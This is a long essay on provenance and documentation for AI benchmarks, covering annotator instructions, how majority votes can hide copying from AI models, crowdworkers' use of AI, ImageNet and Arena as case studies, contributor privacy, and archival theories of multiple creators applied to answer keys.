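The instructions given to contributors can change their answers. If a compiler asks doctors which drug they would prescribe, a doctor in Lagos may choose one that local pharmacies stock. If she asks which drug the guidelines recommend, the same doctor may choose another. A compiler who rewords the instructions this way on the second day has answers to two different questions, and she can't separate them unless she kept the dates of the change and of each answer.

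Recruitment matters too. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 creators of datasets, including several well-known language benchmarks. One had helped film people assembling IKEA furniture. Most of the actors were students from the team's computer science department, and only a quarter were women. Standard software for tracking body positions did worse on the women, possibly because of differences in clothing. Anyone who tests a new system on those films needs to know who is in them.

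Orr and Crawford point out that different people often handle different parts of a dataset, so nobody can vouch for all of it. One creator told them that making datasets isn't really a field: "It's just something people do." That may help explain why none of the 16 resources that Nayeem and Rafiei examined had auditable data about its annotators.

### What a majority vote hides

Benchmark compilers combine several people's answers because the others tend to outvote one person's mistakes. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2008 study in which non-experts' combined judgements matched the quality of experts' judgements on language tasks. Researchers then widely adopted the method for building benchmarks.

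The arithmetic is simple if each annotator has to say whether an existing answer is right or wrong. Suppose five annotators are each correct 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is correct if three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

On 335 questions, the majority would be wrong about 19 times. But if all five paste the questions into the same AI model, and the model is also correct 80% of the time, they all make the same mistakes and the majority is wrong about 67 times. The compiler publishes 335 answers in either case, and the two files look alike.

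Fewer than five people need to copy for this to happen:

| Annotators copying the same model | Majority correct | Questions with a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 94% | 33% |
| Two | 90% | 41% |
| Three | 80% | 52% |
| Four | 80% | 68% |
| Five | 80% | 100% |

Once three of the five annotators copy, they outvote the other two on every question. Agreement also rises as accuracy falls, so a compiler who reports only the rate of agreement could make a bad answer key look good. Five independent annotators who were each 88% accurate would be unanimous about as often as the group with three copiers, but their majority would be right nearly 99% of the time.

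An auditor could expose the copiers by comparing individual answers, but not by using test questions with known answers, because the model passes as many of those as an honest annotator would. Two independent annotators who are each 80% accurate should agree on 68% of these questions, so three people who agree on all 335 are suspicious. To notice this, the auditor needs to know which answers came from the same person.

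Copying a model's answers can improve an answer key if the model is more accurate than the majority. The key is still a poor test of that model, because the model would score 100% against its own answers, even the wrong ones.

Compilers sometimes show annotators an AI model's suggested answer to save time. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes evidence that these suggestions can make annotators less accurate when the model is wrong, because some accept them uncritically. The compiler should therefore record whether annotators saw a suggestion and which model made it.

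Majority voting also hides honest disagreement. If three doctors choose one drug and two choose another, the published answer looks as certain as one all five chose. A hospital might want to exclude such questions, or at least find out whether the two dissenters trained in a different country.

### How many crowdworkers use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the best-known early study, estimated that 33–46% of the workers it studied on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had used a language model to summarise texts. The researchers based this estimate on keystroke records and software trained to recognise AI text. In a later survey of about 800 people on Prolific, a platform for academic research, nearly a third said they had used AI for some of their survey work, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

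In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk a five-minute survey about drones (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged anyone who copied the survey's questions and pasted in outside text, pasted repeatedly into the answer boxes, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%). The samples were small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (roughly 2–19% and 70–93%), but the platforms clearly differed.

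Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used AI. A participant could have drafted an answer in another program and pasted it in, or claimed to have used AI after clicking at random. Xu and Malkin also counted people who used AI only to tidy their grammar as AI users.

A study that Prolific funded found a much lower rate of suspicious responses. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The researchers had checked the detector on surveys that AI systems completed alone, whereas Xu and Malkin also looked for people who pasted in AI text, which probably explains part of the gap. Prolific has a financial interest in a low figure and hasn't let outside researchers test its detector. But both studies found a much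 higher rate on Mechanical Turk, so a benchmark's documentation should at least name the platform.

These rates come from surveys and writing tasks and may not apply to doctors checking medical answers. People have more reason to use AI when they have to write a paragraph than when they only have to pick an option. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether people had used it for the multiple-choice questions.

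Dataset compilers don't always detect AI-written answers or remove them. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed some written by AI. Most of the 44 excluded at least some of these answers, but six kept some without any special treatment, so later users of their data would have no warning.

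Some of the signs that researchers rely on are also doubtful. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 treated unusually fast completion as a clue. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others, a median of about ten minutes compared with six. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish early.

Making AI harder to use can lower the quality of crowdsourced responses. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were now of very low quality. Some people answered open questions with "yes" or "no", and one answered a question about data policy with "traffic jam".

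Companies that hire people to rate chatbots' answers for training have the same problem. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for using AI. An internal document told reviewers not to use AI detectors, which it called unreliable, and to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". A benchmark compiler who dismisses annotators on similar grounds should record how many she dismissed, what evidence she used, and whether she kept their earlier answers.

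### ImageNet

Several groups of people contributed to the labels in ImageNet, which Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. The categories came from WordNet, a database in which researchers at Princeton University had grouped English words by meaning. The ImageNet team searched the web in several languages for photographs of each category. Workers on Mechanical Turk then compared the photographs with a definition of the category and picked the ones that matched. Li later said that almost 50,000 workers from 167 countries had helped.

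The team required more agreement for difficult categories, since people recognise a cat more reliably than a Burmese cat. For each category, at least ten workers voted on a sample of photographs, and the team used the results to decide how many votes the remaining photographs needed. Users of the dataset received each photograph's category but not the workers' votes.

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues repeated the procedure to build new test sets. They had to pay for new votes on the original photographs to estimate how much agreement among workers the first team had required. Existing models scored about 12 percentage points lower on average on a new set meant to match the original, and about two points higher on a set of the photographs that workers had accepted most often. Both sets came from the same pool of candidates, so the required level of agreement accounts for the difference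 of about 14 points. A later analysis traced most of the 12-point drop to noise in the estimated agreement. Access to the original votes might have prevented this confusion.

ImageNet's most notorious fault was in the categories it took from WordNet, which include insults and words such as "kleptomaniac" that no photograph can justify applying to a stranger. In September 2019 Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to these labels with a website that applied them to visitors' photographs. The same month, ImageNet's team announced that it would remove 1,593 of the 2,832 categories of people, along with about 600,000 images. The removals had little effect on the benchmark that most researchers used, which has 1,000 categories, only three of them for people.

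Checking the workers' accuracy wouldn't have revealed this fault, because the team had asked them whether a photograph matched a category and gave them no way to say that the category shouldn't exist. An auditor would have found the cause by tracing the categories back to WordNet, whose creators were organising a vocabulary and had no plans to sort photographs of people.

### Arena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site has no fixed set of items and no answer key, so it isn't a benchmark in the strict sense, although developers and journalists treat its rankings as one.

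Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, not counting ties. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) includes the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1520. A seven-point lead corresponds to winning 51% of the votes.

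An auditor can't repeat this test, because the voters and their prompts change. The log of past votes is the only evidence, so it matters more than the equivalent log for a fixed benchmark. It should contain the prompt, both answers, the exact version of each model, the date, the vote, and a code for the voter. Without that code, nobody outside the site can tell whether 500 votes came from 500 people or from one person, and the margins of error could be too narrow, as with exam questions from the same paper.

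Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million votes, most of which Arena had published. They also scraped a smaller set from the site, including answers in which models identified themselves. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena published a detailed reply:

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
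|---|---|---|
| Private testing | An unstated policy let a few companies test many versions and publish only the best; Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could do this if there was capacity |
| Effect on scores | Choosing the best of many versions inflates the score | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive |
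| Share of data | Fully open models received 8.9%, and models with only their weights published received 29.7% | Open models received 40.9% |
| Training on Arena data | A model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9% | That test has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it isn't evidence about Arena |
| Removed models | 205 of 243 models had quietly disappeared, and Arena listed only 47 as retired | Arena will mark retired models clearly |

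The disagreement about data shares is mostly about definitions. The two shares that Singh and colleagues give for open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%. Arena is also right that a test with an AI judge is indirect evidence about human voters, though a large gain on similar prompts makes an advantage on the site plausible.

Even the 11-point boost that Arena itself estimates from private testing matters when scores are close. In November 2026, it would have lifted the model in seventh place to third. The boost fades as new votes arrive. If luck makes a version's score 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and the next 27,000 votes are unbiased, its combined score is only about one point too high. Arena said that if more than ten versions had been in testing at once, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

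More votes won't remove every advantage of private testing. A company that tries 27 versions may find one that Arena's voters really do prefer, perhaps because it is chattier. Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model. But the Llama 4 model that came second in April 2025 was tuned for conversation, and Meta had released a different version to the public. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that Arena's first response to the paper ignored the unpublished scores, which he thought would help people judge how well a company was doing. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish all such scores permanently and to limit how many versions a company could test privately.

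Removing a chatbot also affects the scores of those that remain. The Bradley–Terry model treats each chatbot's strength as fixed, so a removed chatbot's old results still influence its former opponents' scores, even if visitors mostly asked for poems before its removal and mostly ask for code now. An analyst could check for this with a dated list of removals.

Arena began as an academic project, but by June 2026 its paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The companies Arena ranks are likely customers for that service, so an account of Arena as a creator should name any that pay for it.

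### Identifying contributors without exposing them

The best evidence of who did the work, and how, is also the most intrusive. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, pasted text, mouse clicks and IP addresses, and told participants so in advance. From the addresses, they found that 20 of the 49 people in the Mechanical Turk group had connections closely related to someone else's, a possible sign of coordination. This data would help an auditor, but publishing it could expose the participants.

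Platforms also collect personal data to verify workers' identities. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe against Scale AI, which runs the annotation platform Outlier and helped to create Humanity's Last Exam. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* accuses the company of invasive tracking and of forcing people to undergo biometric checks before they can earn money. Scale AI says that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*. Even if the checks are lawful, a compiler doesn't need copies of the workers' documents. She can record that the platform verified each doctor's licence.

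Identifying annotators can also lead readers to blame the wrong people. In a 2020 study of annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, Milagros Miceli and colleagues found that clients and managers largely decided how annotators should interpret the data, and that annotators had little power to challenge the categories. They later argued that documentation should cover how people produce a dataset, including instructions and working conditions, and that data workers should help write it. If a compiler published the doctors' names but not her own confusing instructions, readers would probably blame the doctors for her mistake.

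She has four main ways to describe contributors without naming them, and she can combine them:

| Option | What an auditor can do | Main risk or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous identifiers | Find every answer from the person who got question 14 wrong | Whoever holds the key can reveal the name |
| Group-level descriptions | See that 9 of 12 doctors trained in one country | Can't connect an error to a person; small groups may identify someone |
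| Restricted access | Inspect payments, times and platform records under an agreement | Most readers must trust the auditor |
| Release of individual answers | Recalculate the majority and look for copying | Patterns of answers may reveal beliefs or identity |

In 2013, Matthew Lease and colleagues pointed out that a Mechanical Turk worker's identifier was also their Amazon account identifier, and could lead to a public profile with their name and product reviews. People who compile benchmarks should therefore replace platform identifiers with random numbers, and use different numbers for each dataset. Otherwise, someone could link a worker's answers about medicine to the same worker's answers about politics.

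Group descriptions can also identify people. "Twelve doctors from six countries" is harmless, but "a retired heart surgeon in Luxembourg" may identify someone as clearly as a name would. The compiler can merge small groups, though this loses some detail.

For a medical benchmark, the best arrangement is probably to release the individual answers under random numbers, with broad group descriptions. A doctor's opinion about a drug dose is unlikely to embarrass anyone, and an auditor can use the answers to detect copying. Payment and platform records can stay under restricted access until a stated deletion date. If the annotators were judging insults or political claims, their individual answers should be restricted too.

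Some contributors prefer credit to anonymity. Orr and Crawford let their interviewees choose whether to be identified by name, identified by the dataset they had created, or kept anonymous. A compiler could offer annotators a similar choice, as long as choosing anonymity didn't reduce their pay.

### The Participation Ledger

Mushkani's *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a more ambitious record, the Participation Ledger, for public-sector AI projects in which residents help to shape a system, for example by labelling pictures of streets. Each contribution gets a permanent identifier and an entry with its date, the contributor's role, the terms of consent and payment, and any limits on reuse. The ledger links the contribution to the change it led to, the new version of the system, and a test that anyone responsible can rerun.

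The custody log for the medical benchmark recorded that the answer to question 14 changed from B to C, but not who had noticed the mistake. A ledger would link the change to a doctor's comment, her pseudonym, her permission to use the comment, and the rescored results. If a later version accidentally reverted to B, repeating the test would reveal the error. The doctor could also receive credit, and perhaps payment, each time her correction proved useful.

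Mushkani checked public documents from four urban projects for the information the ledger requires. Three projects described recruitment in enough detail, but only one described payment as fully. None fully explained the terms of consent or which contributions had led to which changes. These projects made a point of involving the public, so ordinary crowdsourced benchmarks may well do worse.

The proposal is largely untested. Mushkani checked that sample entries fitted the format, but he hasn't reported on its use in a working public system. He warns that it could burden participants with paperwork, encourage people to submit poor contributions for credit, or help an organisation track its critics. A small benchmark team could take the fields for consent, payment and reuse without adopting the rest.

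The ledger's permanence also conflicts with a contributor's right to withdraw. The ledger is designed to expose any deletion or rewriting of an entry, which protects the evidence but may preserve material a contributor wants removed. Mushkani suggests storing hashes in place of the original material where possible. This works poorly for short answers. If the doctor's answer was A, B, C or D, anyone can hash all four letters and see which one matches. The compiler would have to add a long secret code to each answer before hashing it, and destroy the code if the doctor withdrew.

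Even then, the corrected answer to question 14 would remain in every downloaded copy of the benchmark. The compiler can delete the doctor's comment and the key to her pseudonym, and note that a contributor withdrew the explanation for the change. Before the doctors start, the compiler should tell them how much she will be able to delete.

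## Archival models for records with many creators

A forum user, a website and several annotators may all shape a benchmark question before a compiler publishes it. The archival rule that a body of records has one creator doesn't fit such a question. It didn't fit many government files either, and since the 1960s archivists have proposed several ways to replace or loosen it.

### Scott's series system

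Peter Scott joined Australia's Commonwealth Archives Office in 1963. *The Record Group Concept* (Scott, 1966) describes a set of correspondence files that four departments produced in turn from 1903 to 1938. Archivists were supposed to place the set in a single record group, the rough equivalent of a fonds, but Scott thought every way of doing so was bad.

Archivists could assign all the files to the last department, the Interior, which would then appear to have created records 29 years before it existed. They could invent a composite group that matched no real office. Or they could divide the files among the four departments, which would destroy the order in which clerks had kept them. A register of contract immigrants had passed through five departments as a single bound volume, so dividing it would have meant cutting it up.

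Scott solved this by describing the records and their creators separately and connecting them on paper. The basic unit became the *series*, a run of files that share a numbering sequence or come from the same filing process. The registration sheet for the 1903–38 files lists the four departments that recorded them, with dates, and five others that controlled portions of them. It also lists earlier and later series and the indexes needed to find a file. A department's record group became a list of every series it had helped create, and one series could be on several lists. The archives office tried the system in 1964 and then adopted it.

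Scott found that over a quarter of the series in the Australian Archives had more than one creator, according to *Maintaining Records in Context* (2021). But Duchein called Scott's new system "wrong", and the Australian archivist G. L. Fischer argued that no card index could replace keeping an agency's records together on the shelf. In *A Case for Abandonment of 'Respect'*, Smith replied that Duchein had misread Scott as proposing to group documents regardless of origin. Polden, an archivist at the Reserve Bank of Australia who also opposed the change, accepted that some papers were too mixed to separate and that archivists had to describe them in several inventories at once, which Smith took as conceding Scott's point.

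The system's drawback is that it depends entirely on the register. If the register is lost or out of date, the order of the boxes on the shelves can't replace it. Benchmark files have no shelf order, so compilers would give up little by adopting the system.

The sheet would also distinguish the organization that records a benchmark's problems from the one that controls them. For FrontierMath, it would have listed Epoch AI as recording the problems and OpenAI as controlling them. The dates would help document a project such as Arena, which began at a university and became a company.

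### Hurley's parallel provenance

Scott's system worked best for creators who followed one another. Chris Hurley, who had worked with him, wanted to describe creators who were active at the same time. Hurley (2005), in *Parallel Provenance*, uses three terms:

- *Multiple provenance* means that one body after another produced the records, like Scott's four departments.
- *Simultaneous multiple provenance* means that several people or bodies produced them at once, in different ways. The Duke of Wellington's wife wrote and received letters, and he filed them in his bureau.
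- *Parallel provenance* means that the creators belong to different wider settings, each of which gives the records a different meaning. Hurley calls such a setting an "ambience".

This last definition, from the second of his two articles, is more useful than the one in the first. In the first, he defined parallel provenance as producing the same thing in the same way at the same time, which he calls joint creation in the second.

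Hurley's main example is the Stolen Generations, the Aboriginal children whom Australian authorities took from their families. In one setting, the government's files document how officials carried out a policy, and in another they document what happened to the children. Some of those affected describe the files as "our" family histories. He wanted archivists to link the files to both settings instead of treating the government's as the only valid one.

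Hurley also showed that the traditional rules don't reliably lead to a single answer. He compared the finding aids of three archives that hold records from the Port Phillip District, which belonged to New South Wales until it became the colony of Victoria in 1851. The archive in Sydney treated the records as part of New South Wales, and the one in Melbourne treated its share as the beginning of Victoria's. The National Archives had received the customs records from Victoria but described them as an inheritance from New South Wales.

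An annotator's work on a benchmark has parallel provenance too. A doctor's answer to a question is both part of the answer key and a piece of paid work that the platform timed and accepted or rejected. An auditor who suspects that doctors rushed their answers needs to examine the answers in both contexts.

Hurley would link a document only to people and bodies who verifiably took part in the events that made it a record. He also wanted each link to state its type and dates, since "creator" could mean the person who wrote a letter, the one who authorised it, or the one who filed it. The drawback is that someone has to define all these types of link, which Hurley acknowledged he had not yet done.

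### Society and co-creators

The Canadian archivist Tom Nesmith went further with *societal provenance*, the idea that a record's origins include the society around its creator. His example is a journal that the fur trader Steinbruck wrote on birchbark in 1802–03. A conventional entry would name Steinbruck and his employer, the North West Company. Nesmith adds that Aboriginal communities already wrote on birchbark, that Steinbruck had married an Aboriginal woman, and that trade between Aboriginal people and Europeans shaped what he recorded. Nesmith also includes the family that kept the journal and the editors and translators who turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999.

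This explains why the journal exists in the form it does, which the employer's name alone can't. It can also draw attention to people whom a creator's name leaves out. Boiteau (2026), who argues for "plural provenance" in records about Indigenous peoples, recalls finding information about them scattered across government and private collections in Manitoba. But societal provenance has no obvious limit. For MMLU, it would include the American examination system and the publishers who put free practice questions online. These help explain the benchmark's American slant, but one could also include the history of American universities.

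*Recognizing Co-Creators in Four Configurations* (Wickner, 2019) gives a more specific list of co-creators for web archives: social forces, users and uses, the subjects of the archive, and technical agents such as crawlers. A benchmark compiler could use the list to identify contributors she might otherwise forget, such as the patients behind her case histories or the software that selected her questions.

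Gilliland (2012), in *Contemplating Co-creator Rights in Archival Description*, notes the concern that the word "co-creator" could give a false sense of agency to people who took part unwittingly or under coercion. "Author of the source text, not asked" is a more accurate label for someone whose bug report became a SWE-bench task.

### Putting the links in a graph

Scott's cards can be represented as a graph in which each record, person and activity is a point and each connection is a labelled line between two points. Software can then follow the lines in either direction. Cook argued in 1993 that shared databases required something like this, because dividing one data file among several departments' fonds made no sense, and assigning it to one department hid the other departments' part in it.

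Records in Contexts, the newer descriptive standard from the International Council on Archives, describes records, agents, activities and rules separately and then links them, whereas ISAD(G) describes a fonds from the top down. An agent can be a person, a group, a position or a piece of software. The standard has separate links for owning, managing and holding a record. Version 1.0 of its conceptual model came out in 2023. The 2016 draft cited both *The Record Group Concept* and *Parallel Provenance*.

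PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, comes from computing. Its three basic types are entities (things such as files), activities and agents. An activity *uses* one entity and *generates* another, and an entity can be *derived from* an earlier one. An agent is *associated with* an activity and may have *acted on behalf of* another agent. PROV suits processing steps, while Records in Contexts is more useful for describing institutions and custody.

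In a hypothetical case, a student posted a medical question on a forum in 2019, from memory, with A as the answer. An exam site copied the question, and a benchmark compiler later copied it from the site. The compiler asked three doctors to check it. Two chose A, but the third chose D because a treatment guideline had changed. The compiler published A, and a second team then reused the question in a harder benchmark. In August the compiler reread the third doctor's comment and changed the answer to D.

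| Date | Entity | Derived from | Activity | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Forum post, answer A | An unidentified exam | Posting | Forum user |
| 2021 | Exam site's page, answer A | Forum post (inferred) | Copying | Site editor |
| 5 March | Question text and draft answer A | Exam site's page | Capture | Compiler |
| 12 March | Three votes: A, A, D | Question text | Checking | Annotators 1, 2 and 3, on the compiler's behalf |
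| 1 April | Answer A, version 1.0 | Draft answer and three votes | Majority vote | Compiler |
| 20 June | Harder question, answer A | Question text and version 1.0 answer | Adding six options | Second team |
| 9 August | Answer D, version 1.1 | Annotator 3's vote and the new guideline | Revision | Compiler |

The site didn't credit the forum, so the compiler inferred the link between them from the dates and wording. She should label it as an inference.

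An auditor who learns that the forum post is unreliable can use software to follow the derivation links forward from the post and find every item that depends on it. The question's text appears in both versions of the compiler's benchmark and in the second team's harder benchmark. The post's answer appears only in version 1.0 of the compiler's benchmark and in the second team's. The second team should be told that its benchmark still contains an answer the compiler has withdrawn.

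This works because the graph represents the text and the answer as separate entities. The labels on the links also matter, because in PROV a revision is a kind of derivation. If the compiler had recorded answer D as a revision of answer A, a program that followed every derivation link would have reported that D depends on the post, even though the post's answer had been rejected.

The auditor might also ask who could have changed this answer. The software traces answer A in version 1.0 back to the compiler, the three annotators, the site editor and the forum user. Based on the votes, either of the first two annotators could have changed the majority by choosing D. The third had already voted for D and couldn't have changed the result alone.

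This list is still incomplete because it contains only people who did something. An assistant with the compiler's password or an administrator at the hosting company could also have edited the file, but PROV doesn't describe what people had permission to do. The auditor needs dated links showing who controlled the file, like the ones on Scott's registration sheet. Records in Contexts can supply them through its links for owning, managing and holding.

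A graph can also be too coarse. Suppose a script reads 50 exam papers and writes 1,000 questions, and the compiler records only that the script used the papers and generated the questions. Under PROV, software can't infer from this record that a particular question came from a particular paper. A program that ignored this rule would trace every error to all 50 papers. The compiler has to record each question's source separately.

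Storing this detail is easy for a benchmark of ordinary size. At 20 links per question, 335 questions need 6,700 links, and a script can add the ones that every question shares. Storing it is harder for image collections. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (Vonderhaar, Procko and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each image's history inside the image file, in a linked-data format, but concedes that this may be difficult for hundreds of thousands of images. The paper's example also shows that a record can stay attached to an image and still be wrong, since it names a picture of two dogs "image_of_person".

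### Maemura's lessons for AI data

Emily Maemura, an information scholar at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, led the 2018 study of web collections mentioned earlier. In a talk, *Archives as Data and Data as Archives*, she reported on workshops about using computational methods on archival collections. Her article on AI training data instead interprets datasets as a kind of archive. Jo and Gebru drew lessons from archives in 2020, but Maemura thinks such lessons should begin with provenance.

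Her case study is the Data Provenance Initiative, and mainly the 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues on the gaps in existing provenance tools. She examines how they use three ideas:

- *Authenticity* mostly means tracing a file to its source and detecting tampering. Maemura links this to scientific computing, where lineage helps others to reproduce a result, and argues that it makes AI data look more objective than it is.
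- *Evidence* pulls in two directions. Treating a dataset as a body of facts supports its scientific standing, but US copyright law doesn't protect facts. The same data is also a commercial product, which copyright claims from writers and artists could disrupt.
- *Creators* are mostly copyright holders who want payment, control and credit. "Dataset creators" are institutions such as universities and companies. Annotators hardly feature.

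She concludes that the Initiative treats provenance mainly as a way to find one rights holder and avoid legal trouble, with ethics second.

Maemura seems partly right. People auditing licences have no reason to ask how annotators understood their instructions. For a benchmark, that understanding can matter more than copyright, because the annotators' answers may be the answer key. But she bases a broad claim about AI research on a close reading of one group's work, which she considers representative. Her claim about a single rights holder is too strong, because the group's later audit also covered the terms of each dataset's sources.

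The first of Maemura's three lessons is that authenticity and evidence are always partial and political. She cites Harris on what archives lose and Hegarty on gaps that people leave deliberately. This lesson supports keeping selection records for a benchmark. But not every answer is open to interpretation, since an arithmetic problem has the same answer whoever selected it.

Her second lesson is to think of creators as more than holders of legal rights. She draws on Michelle Caswell and Marika Cifor, who argued in 2016 that archivists have responsibilities to the records' creators, the people the records are about, the people who use them, and the wider community. In the medical example, the compiler would consider whether the forum user would want the post reused, and whether a patient could recognise her own case in it. The compiler would also consider the hospital that relies on the score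 and the people it treats.

The third lesson is that no documentation standard can solve the problem alone, because describing data involves interpretation. Maemura therefore proposes trained "data archivists", who would interpret datasets, work with their creators and communities, and describe the data from collection to use. She argues that standards won't lead to ethical AI unless someone also funds this work.

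The invented question supports her here. A form can have a box for "source", but a person had to work out that the exam site had probably copied the forum, and a trained archivist would know to mark that link as inferred. But she reports no trial of the role, so nobody knows whether a data archivist would find problems that a careful compiler or an auditing program would miss. A benchmark repository could test this by assigning an archivist to half of its new submissions and comparing the errors and omissions that auditors later find in each half.

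### When an auditor should stop

Duff and Harris, in *Stories and names*, believe that records are "always in the process of being made". If they are right, and society is also part of provenance, no description can be complete. The forum user learned the answer from a lecturer, who learned it from a textbook, whose publisher had reasons for commissioning it. An auditor with only a week therefore needs a rule for when to stop tracing these origins.

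| Rule | Whom it covers for version 1.0 of the invented question | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name the single creator | The compiler | Everyone who supplied or checked the answer |
| Find the rights holders | The compiler and possibly the forum user | Annotators who gave up their rights, and people with early access |
| Go back two derivation links | The compiler, the annotators and the exam site | The forum post, which is three links back |
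| Include everyone who verifiably took part | All of the above, with the forum user | People who saw the answers but did nothing to them |
| Include whatever could change the interpretation of a score | Anyone whose actions or access could matter to that score | Facts that become important only for a later use |

Hurley's participation rule is a good default for naming contributors, but it can miss a company that sees the questions early without helping to make them. The last rule covers that company. MacNeil (2005) reports that one purpose of archival description is to document the context, structure and content of material so that people can understand it. The last rule also fits this purpose, because what people most need to understand about a benchmark is its scores.

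Taken literally, "could change the interpretation" excludes almost nothing. For a particular comparison, though, an auditor can sometimes calculate a limit. Suppose one system answers ten more questions correctly than its rival on a benchmark of 335. If the auditor removed a question of unknown origin, the lead could shrink by one at most. If she found that its answer was wrong and corrected it, the lead could shrink by two, because the leader might lose a point and the rival gain one. With *u* untraced questions and a lead of *L*, corrections to those questions can't erase the lead as long as

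2*u* < *L*

If the lead is ten questions, she can stop once only four remain untraced. Even if all four answers were wrong, the leader would still be two ahead. She should start with the source that supplied the most questions, because that reduces *u* fastest. If the systems are one question apart, she would have to trace everything, and it would make more sense to call the result a tie.

This rule has two large gaps. It covers only the origins of individual questions, so the auditor still has to investigate anything that affects the whole benchmark, such as who paid for it, who saw it early and how the compiler filtered it. It also applies to only one comparison. A hospital in another country might not care which system leads but would want to know whether the questions follow its treatment guidelines.

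The compiler can't predict all these uses, so she should record whatever is easy to capture at the time rather than apply the auditor's rule, and leave the auditor to decide how much of it to investigate. Neither of them needs to research the history of medical education unless doing so would change how somebody uses the score.

### The case for a definite creator

Someone who prefers the classical rule could object that having many creators makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If the second team's benchmark still has the wrong answer, the team can blame the compiler, who can blame two annotators, who can blame the exam site. Duchein's tests required a creator to have a responsible head, which is useful because that person can act on complaints. After the complaints about FrontierMath, Epoch AI had directors who could apologise and change its policy, but if the creator is "society",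 nobody in particular is responsible for correcting an answer key.

Hurley has some sympathy with this worry. Scott had defined an agency strictly, as part of an organisation with its own independent recordkeeping system. By 1999 the National Archives of Australia had relaxed this definition, so that an agency "will usually have" such a system. Hurley thought the change undesirable until archivists had a better definition of creation, because a loose idea of the creator lets people attach almost anything to a record and call it provenance.

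A benchmark with many creators can still be accountable if someone is answerable for each decision, and a graph can record who that is if it includes the right links. In the invented example, the annotators acted on the compiler's behalf, so she is responsible for the answers she published in versions 1.0 and 1.1. The second team is responsible for copying answer A without checking it. If the compiler told them about the change, they are also responsible for not correcting it after August. The forum user gets credit for the question but has no duty to maintain someone else's benchmark.

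A benchmark's documentation should therefore list all the known contributors and, for each version, name one person or organisation to deal with errors. If the compiler's team breaks up, a repository could take over that duty, and the graph would need one more dated link.
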